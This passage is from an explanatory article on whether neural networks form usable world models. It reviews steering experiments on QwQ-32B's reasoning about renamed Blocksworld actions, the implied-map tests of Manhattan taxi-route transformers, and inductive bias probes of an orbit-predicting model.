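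For the rest, accuracy ranged from 5% to 48%. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the model does worst when the new words form a coherent story of their own, because their usual meanings are then harder to set aside. Gardening and law fit this explanation. Cooking fits less well, because it is just as coherent but its accuracy was slightly above the median. Invented words also fit poorly, since they have no usual meanings but did worse than mysticism. Direct contradiction may matter as much as coherence, as in the handling-objects vocabulary, where "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down.

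### How the representations of actions change

To see what happens during the reasoning, the researchers collected the activations wherever the model mentioned an action, at intervals of 200 tokens. They then calculated a *vector*, or list of numbers, for each action in three steps:

1. Average the activations over all mentions of the action near a given point in the reasoning. Call the result r(a, N) for action a in vocabulary N.
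2. Subtract the average for all the actions in that vocabulary. What remains is whatever distinguishes this action from the others.
3. Average the remainders for the same action over all the vocabularies, which should cancel out anything that belongs to a particular word.

As a formula, the shared vector for an action is

v(a) = average over N of [ r(a, N) − average over a′ of r(a′, N) ]

If the model works out what the actions do, "attack" in one vocabulary and "illuminate" in another should come to have similar vectors, because both mean picking up a block. Their similarity increased during reasoning and levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, around the point where the model usually stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. Vectors for different actions moved apart. The vectors from ordinary Blocksworld also became more like the shared ones during reasoning, so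 the model seems to build this kind of representation even when the action names already match what the actions do.

To test whether the vectors affect the answers, the researchers took them from a late stage of successful reasoning and injected them at an early stage of new problems. Wherever an action's name appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activations h in one layer with

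(2/3) × h + (1/3) × v

and rescaled the result to the original size. They did the same for the words that describe states, such as "harmony" for an empty hand. If the vectors encode what the words mean in the puzzle, the model gets this information several thousand tokens early.

With the Mystery Blocksworld names, the vectors for that vocabulary raised accuracy from 33% to 43%, and the shared vectors raised it to 44%, each at the best of four layers. Most vocabularies gained much less. The average gain across 14 vocabularies was at most 1.8 points in any one layer.

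The statistical evidence for these average gains is weak. The researchers report eight one-sided tests, three of which gave p-values below 0.05, the lowest being 0.021. A standard correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none reached.

The controls support a causal role for the vectors, but not in every layer:

- **Random vectors.** In the early layers, these also raised accuracy, presumably because they disrupted the misleading ordinary meanings. In layer 20, they lowered it slightly, while the real vectors raised it.
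- **Swapped vectors.** Here, for example, "pick up" received the vector for "stack". This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as it should if the vectors carry the meanings of particular actions. But from about layer 30 it helped roughly as much as the correct vectors, which the researchers cannot fully explain.
- **Subtraction.** Removing the vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing swapped ones.

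In another experiment, the researchers completely replaced the activations for the action names with shared vectors. QwQ-32B did better with the correct vectors than with swapped ones. But it remained reasonably accurate even when every action had the same vector, so it must have gotten much of the information it needed elsewhere, perhaps from the rules in the prompt or its own earlier reasoning.

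QwQ-32B was made by training a *base model*, Qwen2.5-32B, to reason at length. When the base model read QwQ-32B's reasoning, its vectors converged much as QwQ-32B's did, only slightly more slowly. Yet it solved none of the Mystery problems by itself. The ability to give a familiar word a new meaning from context therefore doesn't come from the reasoning training, and it isn't enough for planning. The training seems to have taught the model to write the long exploration from which the new meanings emerge.

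### Valid directions and an impossible map

A network can also plan successfully while its outputs imply a world that could not exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes, one from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and one from random walks.

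All three networks gave directions that followed real streets to the destination in at least 96% of tests on new pairs of places. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. But checking only whether the next turn is legal is a weak test of whether a network knows the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

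They therefore used two stricter measures. *Compression* checks whether the network treats two routes alike when they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, since the same continuations are then possible. *Distinction* checks whether it treats routes differently when the intersection or destination differs. Distinction recall is the share of real differences in possible continuations that the network captures.

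| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when they could not explain a route without one. The maps contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Random mistakes can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes that were correct, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

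The researchers tested the consequences by forcing detours, replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With detours at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its journeys validly. At 10% of turns, it completed 6%. Behavioural cloning has the same weakness. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network had no examples of recovering from one. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% of its journeys with detours at half of all turns. It was also larger and had trained on about 30 times as many routes, so the variety of those routes may not be the only reason it did better.

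Othello-GPT shows the same split. On the new measures, the version trained on random games scored 98% for compression and the version trained on championship games scored zero. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-games version still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship version. There was a hint of this in the probe results. The board that probes recovered from the championship version's best layer was wrong on 9.4% of squares, about six of 64, and a single wrong disc can change which moves are legal.

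The compression score can make a network look worse than it is. The test samples 30 continuations and counts a complete failure if the network allows even one turn after one route but not after the other. If the continuations average 50 turns, a network that makes a random error once in 2,000 turns will fail about half the time, as the random-walk network did.

A later study of the same network, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), reports that it contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan. On this account, the errors come from the mechanisms that locate the taxi on the map and guide it. Drawing a map from the network's outputs cannot separate these errors from errors in the internal map. So the random-walk network is no longer good evidence that accurate prediction can coexist with a false map, although its navigation was still unreliable. The finding does not cover the two networks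 trained on shortest routes, which did far worse on the compression, distinction and detour tests.

The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four methods using taxi routes. The best method, which also trains a network to predict its own next internal state, scored 0.71 for compression and handled detours better than the others.

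### Planets, ellipses and forces

A network might represent the structure of a problem but use it only for the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*. The researchers train the network further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then examine how it generalises from them, rather than reading its activations as an ordinary probe does.

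The researchers first trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network to predict this force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

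In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not represent the force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

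Both networks can predict an undisturbed orbit, but they would need different updates if the mechanism changed. If the sun lost half its mass, a planner that represents the force law would have to change only one number. An ellipse fitted to the old orbit would not help predict the new one.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave networks 100 examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, and checked whether the networks extended the labels board by board. Their Othello transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, did no better than an untrained copy. The different boards it treated alike tended to have the same legal moves, which are all a network needs to know to predict the next legal move.

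But the earlier training did help with more natural questions about the board. The network was 96% accurate at judging whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% without that training. It therefore had useful information about the whole board, even though it did not generalise arbitrary labels in the way the researchers were measuring.

### What each method can miss

A planner needs an accurate representation, a correct estimate of its current state and a reliable way of choosing actions. The methods used to study QwQ-32B and the taxi networks each examine only part of this, so their results do not contradict each other. QwQ-32B built similar representations for the same action under different names but still failed two thirds of the Mystery problems. The random-walk network had an accurate map but still made navigation errors.

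A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and it can miss information in a form that nobody thought to look for, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. It also gives little idea of how much an error matters. For example, one probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in a network that could hardly handle detours.

Steering can show that a representation matters, but failing to change the output doesn't show that the representation is irrelevant. In Othello-GPT, when researchers altered the representation of a square in one layer, the next layer could restore the original disc from information elsewhere in the network, so they had to repeat the change in several layers to make it last. Steering can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to the representation being tested, as random vectors did in QwQ-32B's early layers.

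Behavioural tests such as detours and compression measure what matters to someone who relies on the planner, but they can't locate the fault. The inductive bias probe involves extra training that changes the network, so the result may depend on the amount of training and the tasks used. Both of Vafa and colleagues' methods require the researcher to know the true states in advance, which is easy for a board game but hard for a building.

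None of these experiments changes what an action does. Kharlapenko and colleagues' vocabularies are renaming tests, and a detour doesn't change the streets themselves. Kharlapenko and colleagues' vectors would make a mechanism test possible. Suppose the prompt gives "feast" the changed unstacking rule from the three-block example, so that the block lands on the table. If the model represents what the action does, its vector for "feast" should move away from the shared vector for unstacking, and injecting the shared vector should make the model's plans worse. If the vector doesn't move, the model is probably matching "feast" to a familiar role without using the new rule.
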